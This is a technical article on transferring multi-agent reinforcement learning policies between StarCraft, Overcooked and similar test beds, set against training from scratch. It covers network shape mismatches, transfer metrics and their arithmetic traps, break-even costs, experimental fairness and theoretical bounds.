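# Transfer of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies to new environments, compared with training from scratch

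## Multi-agent policies, maps and what transfer means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in one shared environment through trial and error, guided by rewards. Researchers use it for simulated battles and football matches, and for teams of robots that must find their way around one another. Training normally starts with random networks on a single map and runs for millions of rounds of practice. If the map then changes, the simplest option is to train new networks from scratch. Transfer instead reuses what the agents learned on the first map (the source task) on the second (the target task). Whether this saves any practice depends first on whether the old networks fit the new map at all, and then on what the team learned and how the two maps differ.

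### The task and the learners

A cooperative task is usually described formally as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩. At each step the world is in a state s from the set S. Each of the n agents receives a private observation from Z, which the function O derives from s, and picks an action from U. These actions form the joint action **u**. The function P(s′ | s, **u**) gives the probability of each possible next state, and r(s, **u**) gives a single reward to the whole team. One such round is an environment step, and the amount of training is usually measured in these steps. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from its own past observations and actions. The team aims to maximise the expected value of r₀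 + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

P and r depend on the joint action, so an agent cannot predict the result of its own action without knowing what the other agents do. *MA-JEPA* (2026) points out that in a StarCraft battle, whether an enemy survives an attack depends on what the attacker's teammates do at the same moment.

Most implementations use parameter sharing, which means they train one policy network and every agent runs a copy of it on its own observations. This reduces the number of weights and lets each agent learn from the others' experience, but Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *MARL-GPT* that it may limit variety where agents need specialised roles. The usual fix is to add the agent's number to its observation, so that copies of the same network can behave differently.

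A second common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information in the simulator, including the full state. Once training ends, each agent acts only on its own observations.

Three algorithms recur throughout the transfer literature. In IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation), each agent learns from its local observations alone, using PPO, which shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far one update can move it. MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) uses the same method, but its critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, receives the global state during training. QMIX, described at length in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), has no separate policy network. Each agent's network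 scores its possible actions, and a "mixing" network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one team value, Q_tot. The mixing network must satisfy ∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a, so raising one agent's score never lowers the team value. The team value is therefore highest when each agent takes its own best-scoring action, which the agents can do without the mixing network.

### The test beds

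The most common test bed is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II. It keeps only small battles, without the game's economy or army building. Each learning agent controls one soldier, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent can observe units within 9 game units of itself and shoot at those within 6. By default, agents are rewarded for damage, kills and winning, but researchers usually report win rates.

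Most SMAC map names give the number and type of units on each side, with m for Marines, s for Stalkers (which shoot) and z for Zealots (which fight at close quarters). The learning team comes first and the enemy follows "vs", so 3s5z_vs_3s6z pits three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots. If a name has no "vs", as in 3m or 3s5z, both sides have the same units. A few names, such as corridor and MMM2, have to be looked up.

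Unit types and starting positions on a given SMAC map never change, a weakness that matters for transfer. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this helps the agents by training policies that received only the time step and the agent's number. On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, these blind policies did as well under MAPPO as policies with full observations. They failed under both MAPPO and QMIX on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m. A high win rate on a source map may therefore reflect little more than a memorised sequence of moves, and there is no obvious reason why that sequence would help elsewhere.

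Their replacement, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random for every battle and gives units their true sight and attack ranges (with a minimum attack range of 2). Blind policies failed on all of its maps. The probabilities are the same in training and testing, so a good SMACv2 score shows that a team can handle new draws from the distribution it trained on, but does not by itself show transfer to a different task.

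Overcooked is a cooking game on a grid. Agents collect onions, put them in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) generates new kitchens automatically at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 kitchens measure 6 to 7 tiles a side, with obstacles on about 15% of the floor, and one agent can often do the whole job. Level 3 kitchens measure 10 or 11 tiles a side, with obstacles on about 35% of the floor. This tends to cut the kitchen into separate regions, so agents have to pass ingredients and dishes to each other across the counters. The agents observe the entire kitchen, so this version drops only the "partially observable" part of the formal definition.

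Google Research Football is a simulated football game in which the learning agents control players on one side. Its scenarios range from short attacking drills to full matches. POGEMA is a test bed for multi-robot pathfinding. Robots on a grid with obstacles must each reach a goal without getting in one another's way, and each robot observes only the cells around it.

### What can change

A target task can differ from its source in six main ways.

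- The layout: walls, counters, narrow passages, starting positions.
- The size of the team, or of the enemy force.
- The types of unit, and with them speed, range and health.
- The opponent. SMAC's script plays at a fixed difficulty setting by default, and an experimenter could swap in a weaker script or a learned enemy.
- The reward. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a version that pays only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which turns the same battle into a much harder learning problem.
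- The teammates. Tomilin and colleagues also keep the task and change the partner, using simple scripted partners, planning programs and separately trained agents.

Experiments often change several of these at once. *ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026) includes a transfer from 3m to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which changes the team's size, its unit types and the balance of forces. Nobody can attribute the result on such a pair to any single difference.

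### Why an ordinary network does not load

Akula and colleagues also test a pair that looks much gentler, from 3m to 8m. It has the same kind of soldier and the same scripted enemy, with eight a side instead of three. An ordinary policy network cannot make even this move. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the sizes involved:

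| Map | Observation (numbers per agent) | Global state | Actions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 30 | 48 | 9 |
| 2s3z | 80 | 120 | 11 |
| 8m | 80 | 168 | 14 |

Each agent has six fixed actions (four moves, "stop", and "do nothing" for dead units) plus one attack action per enemy. The observation also grows with the number of units. For a Marine, it has four numbers about movement, five for each enemy (whether it is visible, its distance, its two relative coordinates and its health), five for each teammate, and one for the Marine's own health. That gives 4 + 3×5 + 2×5 + 1 = 30 numbers on 3m and 4 + 8×5 + 7×5 + 1 = 80 on 8m.

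The standard agent network of Samvelyan and colleagues has an input layer, a recurrent layer of 64 units that serves as memory, and an output layer with one score per action. In the SMAC input layout printed in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), the input combines the agent's observation, its last action and its number, which gives 30 + 9 + 3 = 42 entries on 3m and 80 + 14 + 8 = 102 on 8m. A network built for 3m therefore has the wrong input width for 8m, and its output layer lacks five of the attack actions. Only the recurrent layer has the same shape on both maps. The networks used only in training don't fit either. A MAPPO critic built for 48 state numbers cannot take 168 as input, and a QMIX mixing network built for three agents has no inputs for the other five.

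A small change to a map can be enough to stop a trained policy from running on it. Going from 3s5z to 3s5z_vs_3s6z adds one enemy Zealot, which raises the action count from 14 to 15 and the global state from 216 numbers to 230 (*Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), standard MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX agents won every battle on 2s3z but could not run on 3s5z because their output layers had a fixed number of actions. In *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hu, Hady and colleagues describe the restriction to a fixed set of agents as typical of methods with centralised training.

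Matching lengths would not be enough either, because the same position in an observation can hold different information on different maps. In the table above, 2s3z and 8m both have observations of 80 numbers, but those on 2s3z include shields and unit types, which those on 8m leave out. On 3m the twentieth number describes the first teammate, while on 8m it describes the fourth enemy. A network trained on 3m and enlarged to fit 8m would therefore receive data about an enemy where it had learned to expect data about a teammate.

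*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes SMAC as particularly hard for transfer because its maps vary so much in their units and set-up. A standard fix for the mismatch in sizes is zero-padding, which reserves enough slots for the largest map and fills the unused ones with zeros so that the same network loads on every map. But the weights for an input that is always zero on the source map are not trained. If the source map has three enemies, the weights that handle a fourth enemy on 8m are still at their random starting values. Some researchers instead redesign the network to accept any number of units, and others place a trainable adapter in front of the old network.

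In some test beds, a network trained on one task can be loaded for another without changes. Tomilin and colleagues define their kitchens so that observations and actions keep the same form from task to task, and a POGEMA robot observes a patch of fixed size however many robots share the grid. The network's behaviour may still not be useful in the new task.

### Three ways to meet a new map

Once the network fits, it can be used in two ways. In zero-shot transfer, the agents run the trained policy on the target task without training it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training from the old weights. Both are compared with training from scratch, where the agents learn the target task from random weights, ideally with the same algorithm and network design.

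Zero-shot and fine-tuning results can disagree. Suppose a team has learned to concentrate its fire, but also to march to a spot that is a dead end on the new map. Its zero-shot win rate may be zero, yet a little fine-tuning might correct the march without losing the concentrated fire. Conversely, a policy can start out well but improve so slowly that a team trained from scratch overtakes it.

### Why teams are harder to move than single agents

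Unlike a single agent, a team has to carry over the arrangement between its members as well as their skills. Akula and colleagues say this is why methods for single agents do not extend directly to teams. Part of that arrangement is convention, meaning habits that work only because everyone shares them. If two cooks always pass on the left, neither needs to look. Passing on the right would work equally well, but the habit becomes useless or even harmful as soon as one cook drops it or a new wall blocks the left side.

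Some conventions fail just because the number of units changes. "Everyone shoots the weakest enemy" works well for three Marines, but with 27, most of the shots hit a target that is already dead. The team then needs to split its fire, which it never had reason to learn. Similarly, a pair of Overcooked agents trained in small open kitchens may have learned to cook side by side, each making its own soup. In a divided kitchen they have to hand items to each other, which they have never practised. Tomilin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that Overcooked agents rely on incidental features of a fixed layout and do badly when it changes slightly.

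Fine-tuning is also difficult because each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and they are learning too. A good response to a teammate may become a poor one once the teammate's weights change. Training from scratch has the same problem, but the agents start with no coordination to lose. With parameter sharing, every update changes all the teammates at once, so a correction that helps the agent at the front can spoil the timing of the one behind it. Tomilin and colleagues warn that this dependence between agents can make the whole team fail when one agent forgets.

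## How to measure a gain over training from scratch

To measure the gain from transfer, researchers compare two learning curves on the target task, one for the transferred team and one for a team trained from scratch. Each curve plots performance (win rate, soups delivered, reward) against environment steps. There are several ways to reduce the two curves to a single number, and one can show a gain while another shows a loss.

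### Five measures on one pair of curves

Most of the measures in use come from *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of single-agent work that lists jumpstart, time to threshold, asymptotic performance, total reward and the ratio of total rewards. In continual reinforcement learning, where agents learn one task after another, the usual measure is forward transfer. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the measure built into the common benchmarks.

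An invented example shows how the measures relate. Suppose two teams each train for 10 million (10M) steps on a new StarCraft map. The team trained from scratch wins no battles for the first 2M steps, improves steadily to a 90% win rate at 8M, and stays there. The transferred team wins 30% of its battles before any training on the map, improves steadily to 70% at 2M, and stays there. Let p_T(t) and p_S(t) be the win rates of the transferred and scratch teams after t steps, and let A_T and A_S be the areas under the two curves. A team's AUC is its area divided by the length of training, which equals its average win rate over training.

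| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | p_T(0) − p_S(0) | 0.30 − 0 = +0.30 |
| Time to threshold (60% wins) | steps the scratch team needs − steps the transferred team needs | 6M − 1.5M = 4.5M saved |
| Time to threshold (80% wins) | same | the transferred team never gets there |
| Asymptotic performance | final p_T − final p_S | 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 |
| Total-reward ratio | (A_T − A_S) / A_S | (6.6 − 4.5) / 4.5 = +0.47 |
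| Forward transfer | (AUC_T − AUC_S) / (1 − AUC_S) | (0.66 − 0.45) / 0.55 = +0.38 |

Transfer is the better choice for getting a passable team quickly, but training from scratch is better for getting the best team. No single row of the table is enough to support both recommendations.

The two area measures also depend on when the experimenter stops training. If both teams train for 40M steps and stay on their plateaus, the total-reward ratio falls from +0.47 to −0.12 and forward transfer from +0.38 to −0.46. The scratch team has the higher plateau, so the extra steps lower both measures, which turn negative after 20.5M steps.

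Taylor and Stone acknowledged flaws in their own measures. Jumpstart does not measure learning. Measuring asymptotic performance requires confirming that learning has stopped, which can take prohibitively long. The total-reward ratio changes if the designer adds a constant to the reward, even if the agents behave exactly as before. For example, areas of 1,000 and 500 give a ratio of 1.0, but a bonus that adds 500 to both areas cuts it to 0.5. Time to threshold depends on an arbitrary threshold, as the two rows in the table show. One remedy is to plot the time needed for a range of thresholds, but this gives a curve instead of a single number. Taylor and Stone recommended reporting several measures together, and warned that none of them allows comparisons between different domains.

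In published results, different measures can rank the same methods differently. Mittel, Munukutla and Yadav (2018), in *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, moved an agent from the game Pong to Breakout. Some parallel copies of the agent trained on real Breakout frames, and others on Pong frames that a second network had redrawn to look like Breakout. With two real copies for each redrawn one, the agent reached a fixed score in 319 epochs, against 357 for a three-to-one mix and 435 from scratch. But the three-to-one mix collected the most total reward, 74,932, against 65,376 for two-to-one and 47,960 from scratch. None of the mixes gave a jumpstart (better performance at the start of training). With equal numbers of real and redrawn copies, the agent took 746 epochs to reach the score and collected a total reward of 18,400, which is negative transfer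 on both measures.

Readers also have to check which formula a paper uses, because the same name can refer to different ones. Mittel and colleagues divide one total by the other, so their "transfer ratio" of 1.56 is 0.56 by Taylor and Stone's formula. *ACCRUE* (2026), a paper on robot control, differs more. It defines "forward transfer" as the average success rate while the agent trains on a new task, with no baseline subtracted. By that definition, the transferred team in the example would score 0.66, and the scratch team would score 0.45 even though it transferred nothing. The paper's readers have to compare the results with single-task training themselves.

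The baseline matters as much as the formula. Azran, Danesh and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer*, gave agents a symbolic outline of each task. On their hardest tasks, they reported gains of 23% to 42% in time to threshold and 12% to 37% in jumpstart. Both ranges compare their method with the next best way of describing the task to a transferred agent. The figures may be sound, but they don't measure how much faster the agents learned than they would have from scratch.

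### Two traps in the arithmetic

Any fixed threshold is arbitrary, but comparing how many steps each method needs to reach a percentage of its own final performance, such as 80%, can be misleading. In the example, the transferred team's final win rate is 70%, so its target is 56%, which it reaches after 1.3M steps. The scratch team's final win rate is 90%, so its target is 72%, which it reaches after 6.8M steps. Transfer therefore looks more than five times faster, even though the transferred team never reaches 72%.

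Comparing how many steps each team takes to reach 80% of its own final score favors methods that level off at a low score. A team that rises from a 0% to a 10% win rate in 0.5M steps and then stops improving reaches 80% of its final score after 0.4M steps, which counts as 17 times faster than the scratch team. A policy that never improves is at its final score from step zero. The threshold has to be the same for both teams, and it should be a level that the scratch team reaches.

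Some runs never reach the shared threshold. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) trained single agents on long sequences of tasks and recorded such runs as taking the full training budget. This keeps failed runs in the average but understates how slow they are. Measurement noise can also make a run appear to reach the threshold when it hasn't. Experimenters often estimate a win rate from 32 test battles. A team that wins 70% of the time will win at least 26 of 32, and so appear to pass an 80% threshold, in about one test out of nine. Under the common schedule of one test every 10,000 steps, a run stuck at 70% will usually appear to reach 80% within a few hundred thousand steps. Averaging the curve over several tests or several runs before checking when it crosses the threshold largely removes this problem.

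Forward transfer divides the gain in AUC by 1 − AUC_S, the room for improvement that training from scratch leaves. This is sensible when that room is large, but when AUC_S is near 1, tiny differences in AUC produce huge scores. Suppose a team trained from scratch climbs steadily to a perfect win rate in the first 1M steps of a 100M-step experiment. Its AUC is 0.995. A transferred team that takes 3M steps to get there has an AUC of 0.985. Its forward transfer is −0.01 / 0.005 = −2, although the delay was only 2M steps out of 100M.

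Nearly perfect baselines can make forward transfer misleading. Nath and colleagues tested their method on a sequence of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. On the task of pressing a handle from the side, it had an AUC of 0.95 and a forward transfer of −4.67, while two rival methods, both with an AUC of 0.99, had forward transfers of +0.93 and +0.43. On the task of pushing an object back, it had an AUC of only 0.23 but a forward transfer of +0.23. Averaged over all ten tasks, its AUC was higher than that of training from scratch (the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.02 to 0.12), but its forward transfer was clearly negative (−2.19 to −0.43). A few nearly perfect baselines produced most of this negative effect, so someone who read only the forward-transfer results would wrongly conclude that reusing old policies slowed learning in general. Nath and colleagues note that such baselines amplify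 negative values. They leave out any run where the baseline is within 0.001 of the ceiling, which left one usable seed out of seven on the window-closing task.

The formula gives the wrong sign when the scratch team's AUC is above 1. If the transferred team's AUC is 1.5 and the scratch team's is 1.2, forward transfer is 0.3 / (−0.2) = −1.5, so a gain appears as a loss. With 0.9 against 1.2 it is +1.5, so a loss appears as a gain. Win rates can't exceed 1, but other scores can. Tomilin and colleagues use this formula for Overcooked, where they divide the number of soups delivered by the most a single cook could deliver. Two cooks who cooperate well score above 1, and a baseline that did so throughout training would have an AUC above 1. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) states that a positive value indicates better learning only if the baseline's AUC is below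 1.

Recent papers have tried two fixes. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) replaces the 1 with the largest area among the training curves. For 1.5 against 1.2 this gives 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, which has the right sign. But each method's score then depends on which other methods are in the comparison, and the denominator is zero or negative if no method beats the baseline. *ARROW* (2026) drops the ceiling and computes (p_T(t) − p_S(0)) / (p_S(t) − p_S(0)), so that 0 means untrained and 1 means as good as the scratch run. In the StarCraft example this gives 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 at 10M steps, but at 2M steps the scratch team has not won a battle yet, so the denominator is zero. The plain difference AUC_T − AUC_S doesn't depend on the other methods and requires no division. It is harder to compare across tasks but easier to interpret, and any normalised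 score should come with the two raw areas.

Even a good summary of the whole learning curve can hide a collapse during training. A transferred team may lose its skills in the first updates on the new map and recover later. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) criticizes measures taken only at the end of training for missing such collapses, and adds a score for the worst point during training. In simulation, a temporary collapse only wastes training steps, but for robots that learn while they work, it could matter more than the final score.

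### Counting the source steps

The calculations so far count training only from the team's first step on the target map, so they leave out the transferred team's training on the source task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores source training, from strong transfer, which counts it. To show strong transfer on a graph, an experimenter can shift the transferred team's curve to the right by the number of source steps. The experimenter can also test the policy on the target map at intervals during source training, so that its curve starts at step zero like the scratch team's.

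Suppose source training takes 30M steps, and reaching the same win rate on a new map takes 10M steps from scratch or 2M steps of fine-tuning. In the weak sense, which leaves out source training, transfer is five times faster. In the strong sense, which includes it, transfer to a single new map takes 32M steps, so it is more than three times slower than training from scratch. But source training is needed only once, and fine-tuning saves 8M steps on each new map.

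| New maps | Total with transfer | Total from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32M | 10M |
| 2 | 34M | 20M |
| 3 | 36M | 30M |
| 4 | 38M | 40M |
| 10 | 50M | 100M |

Transfer pays from the fourth map on. In general, if C_source, C_scratch and C_tune are the three costs, transfer to k targets is cheaper when

k > C_source / (C_scratch − C_tune),

which here is 30 / 8 = 3.75. If fine-tuning takes as long as training from scratch, no number of targets is enough. If a team cannot learn the target from scratch at all, C_scratch is in effect infinite and one target is enough.

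The formula holds only if transfer always works. If it fails on a fraction q of the maps, and the experimenter has to train from scratch after each failure, the average number of steps saved per map drops to (1 − q) × C_scratch − C_tune. If one map in four fails, that is 7.5M − 2M = 5.5M steps, and transfer uses fewer steps in total only from the sixth map. The steps used to choose the source also count. An experimenter who trains three source teams and keeps the one that transfers best has used 90M steps, and would need twelve new maps to save at least that many, even with no failures.

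Whether to count the source team's training steps depends on why the team was trained. If a company already has a trained team that it uses every day, it has already used those steps whatever it does next, so it can measure weak transfer, which counts only the steps on the target task. If researchers trained on the source task only to help with a hard target task, they have to count the source steps too. Taylor and Stone made the same distinction in 2009. Most of the methods they surveyed relied on a person to pick suitable source tasks, which makes total training time the natural measure, yet ignored the time spent on those tasks.

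Step counts are also a poor measure of time and money. Narvekar and colleagues note that training time can mean processor time, wall-clock time, episodes or actions. Tomilin and colleagues run 100M steps of their version of Overcooked in about two minutes on one graphics processor, so saving 8M steps there saves about ten seconds. The same reduction would save far more time in SMAC, one of the most computationally demanding multi-agent test beds. Steps also take more computation with larger networks, and networks that accept any number of units tend to be larger than the fixed ones they replace. A method that halves the steps but triples the time per step takes longer overall. The break-even formula works equally well in hours, which are usually the better unit for a practical decision.

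### What a fair comparison needs

The transferred team and the team trained from scratch need the same network. When the ordinary network does not fit the new map, the transferred team gets a redesigned one. If the scratch team keeps the ordinary network, the comparison mixes the benefit of the old weights with the benefit of the new design. Training the redesigned network from random weights as well separates the two benefits. Nath and colleagues used a network with four hidden layers for most of their methods and for their scratch baseline. One older method, ProgNet, came with a two-layer network, so they trained a separate two-layer baseline to calculate its forward transfer.

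The scratch baseline also has to be trained well. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found very different results for the same algorithm on the same map. For QMIX on the SMAC map MMM2, game version and training length explained part of the variation, but results still differed between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail. A transfer method can therefore look good because someone ran the baseline badly, and baseline results copied from another paper are not a safe comparison. Gorsane and colleagues ask that every baseline get the same computing budget for tuning as the new method. For transfer, that means tuning the transfer method and the scratch baseline separately, since a learning rate that suits random weights may damage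 trained ones.

The number of steps the scratch team should get depends on the claim. For weak transfer, both teams should get the same number of steps on the target, and enough of them for the scratch curve to level off. For strong transfer, the scratch team should also get the source steps, which in the break-even illustration means 32M steps on the target map. The extra steps are especially important when the claim is that a team "cannot" learn a map from scratch, because a team that wins nothing after 10M steps may start winning at 15M. Gorsane and colleagues recommend defaults of 2M steps for algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as QMIX, and 20M for those that need fresh experience, such as IPPO and MAPPO. A source phase of 30M steps is 15 times the 2M default, so leaving it out of the comparison hides a very large advantage for the transferred team.

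Experimenters easily forget to include a control team pretrained on an unrelated task. Training on any task teaches a team some generally useful behavior, such as not walking into walls, and moves its weights into a range where updates behave well. If the control team learns the target task as fast as a team pretrained on a supposedly useful task, the similarity between the source and target tasks does not explain the gain. Nath and colleagues ran a version of this test with a method that picks a few earlier policies that seem relevant to the new task and blends them into the new policy. When they blended in the same number of randomly chosen policies instead, the AUC was lower by 0.56 to 0.62 on decision-tree tasks and by 0.17 to 0.34 on grid-navigation tasks (both 95% intervals), so the choice of source mattered a great deal on these tasks. A StarCraft experiment could include a similar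 control by pretraining a team on a map with different units and tactics.

A measured gain also depends on the number of runs, because reinforcement learning gives different results each time, even if only the random seed changes. The seed sets the initial weights and the chance events in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with less computing power might have reported. The published scores, based on 5 to 20 runs, were well above or below the expected values, and one published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed. Even between two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the median score of one could be up to 20% higher than that of the other.

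"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting an interval with every score, computed by the stratified bootstrap. For each task, the experimenter draws as many runs as the original experiment had, at random and with replacement, and then recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. With only three runs per task, these intervals come out too narrow. The paper also suggests replacing the median or mean with the interquartile mean, which drops the best quarter and the worst quarter of all runs and averages the rest.

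Gorsane and colleagues adopted both tools for cooperative MARL and set the default at 10 training runs, a compromise between accuracy and computation. In one worked example with a single agent on a small task, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that about 20 runs were needed for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

The interquartile mean can hide negative transfer because it excludes the lowest quarter of scores. If a method helps on most maps and fails badly on one in five, the failures are left out. Agarwal and colleagues also propose performance profiles, which show the fraction of runs that scored above each possible level. These profiles include the failures, as does a table with one row for each pair of source and target.

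Nath and colleagues pair each transferred run with a scratch run that uses the same seed, to learn more from a small number of runs. They then calculate how often an average difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each pair's difference were random. With seven pairs there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/128, about 0.016. With five pairs it is 2/32, about 0.06, so an experiment with five seeds cannot reach the customary 0.05 threshold on this test, however large the effect.

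Transfer results depend on the random seed used to train the source policy, as well as the seeds used on the target task. Ten fine-tuning runs that start from the same saved policy show how reliably that policy transfers, but not whether another policy trained the same way on the same source map would transfer too. This could matter a lot for teams, since two training runs on one map may settle on different conventions, and only one of these may suit the new map. Nath and colleagues note that their results on which tasks help which others rest on source policies from a single seed. A better design is to train several source teams with different seeds and fine-tune from each.

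Finally, the choice of maps can change the result. Gorsane and colleagues took the original SMAC results, in which QMIX beat the simpler algorithm VDN over 14 maps, and recalculated them for two easy, two medium and two hard maps, since papers often report about six. On those six maps the two algorithms performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. Transfer experiments leave far more room for this kind of selection, honest or not, because 14 maps make 182 ordered pairs of source and target, and a paper might show five. Unless the experimenters chose those pairs before they saw any results, or report all the pairs they tried, a few successes are weak evidence that transfer will work on another map.

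## What theory says about starting from a trained policy

Experiments measure transfer only on the pairs of maps tested. For other pairs, theory gives some reasons to expect a gain or a loss, but its guarantees are weaker than they first appear. The theory treats zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning separately.

### How much an unchanged policy can lose

The basic result for an unchanged policy is the simulation lemma. Suppose the source and target tasks share the same states, actions and discount γ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. Let ε be the largest difference between the two tasks' expected rewards in any state, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between their next-state probabilities, which is the largest gap between the two tasks in the probability of any event. With δ = 0.01, the tasks send the team to different states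 at most about once in 100 steps.

Write V(s) for the total reward the policy expects from state s in the source task, and V̂(s) for the same policy in the target. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other and regrouping gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

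The first bracket is at most ε. In the second term the tasks disagree about at most δ of the probability, and landing in the worst state instead of the best costs at most 1/(1 − γ), so the term is at most γδ/(1 − γ). If D is the largest gap in value over all states, the third term is at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

The squared term makes the bound very weak. With γ = 0.99, identical rewards and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, while the maximum return is 100. A team with a perfect score on the source map is therefore guaranteed a return of only 1 on a target that differs in one transition out of a hundred.

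Some of this weakness comes from the algebra. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the recursion counts another δ of probability as misplaced at every step, so after 100 steps it assumes no overlap between the two tasks. At least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the probability still coincides. By tracking that overlap, they get D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) for identical rewards, which is about 49.7 in the example.

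The bound of 49.7 cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of tasks that reaches it. In the source, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the target, each step from that state has a 1% chance of leading to a second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The same policy has a return of 100 in the first task and 50.3 in the second. They also show that the source's best policy, when used in the target, falls short of the target's best policy by at most twice the bound. Here that is 99.5, which again guarantees almost nothing.

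Changing the map usually makes δ far larger than 0.01. A new wall turns a move that always succeeded into one that always fails, so δ = 1 in the state next to it. The lemma uses the largest δ over all states, including those the team never visits. It also applies only when the two tasks share states and actions, which 3m and 8m do not. The lemma can guarantee transfer between nearly identical tasks, but a large bound is not evidence that transfer will fail.

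### When the team itself changes

Teammates who change their behaviour also shift the transitions an agent faces. The proof in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) splits this shift into one part per agent by replacing the old policies with new ones one at a time. If each teammate's action distribution changes by a total variation of 0.01, the combined shift is at most 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n teammates. This limit is 0.039 for four teammates and 0.23 for 26, so it grows roughly in proportion to their number. Under the tight bound, an agent with four such teammates can lose up to 80 of its 100 points, even if its own policy and the map stay the same.

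Sun and colleagues use the split to explain why IPPO and MAPPO work. If all agents' updates stay small together, each agent's policy still improves, and PPO's clipping can keep the updates small. They found that the right clipping range depends strongly on the number of agents, so a range tuned on three Marines may be too wide for fine-tuning on 27.

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, bound the loss when the members of the team change. They describe each agent by a vector of capabilities, such as speed or accuracy, and a weight for its influence on the outcome, and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in the capabilities. The best policy for one team, run by another, then falls short of the second team's own best by at most

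2 (s_max + γ d V_mid) / (γ(1 − γ)) × Ψ,

where d is the number of capabilities, s_max is the scale of the rewards and V_mid is half the most that the first team can collect. Ψ measures how far the team's weighted average capability has moved, plus any change in the weights. With γ = 0.99, three capabilities and totals of up to 100, the bound drops below 100 only if Ψ is under about 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1.

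The bound did better in a small foraging game, where Mahajan and colleagues trained QMIX for a million steps. The bound was close to the measured loss, which varied during training. They suspect that the source policy became steadily more specialised, and so less useful to the other team.

Linearity is a strong assumption. Under the formula for a larger team, adding an agent whose capabilities equal the team's average leaves the best achievable value unchanged. This implies that adding a fourth Marine to three identical ones would make no difference, which is plainly wrong for a StarCraft battle against a fixed enemy.

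If only the reward changes, a single agent can have a much stronger guarantee. It keeps a library of old policies, with a record of how much of each rewarded quantity each policy collects. For a new reward, it uses those records to estimate the value of each action under every policy, then takes the action with the highest value. The result is never worse than any policy in the library. Zhao and Li (2026) proved in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that teammates who each do this separately can end up worse than every policy in the library, because each agent's records date from a time when its teammates behaved differently. The guarantee returns if the whole team switches together to one jointly trained policy, but then the team can't give different agents different goals.

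### What a good start saves in further training

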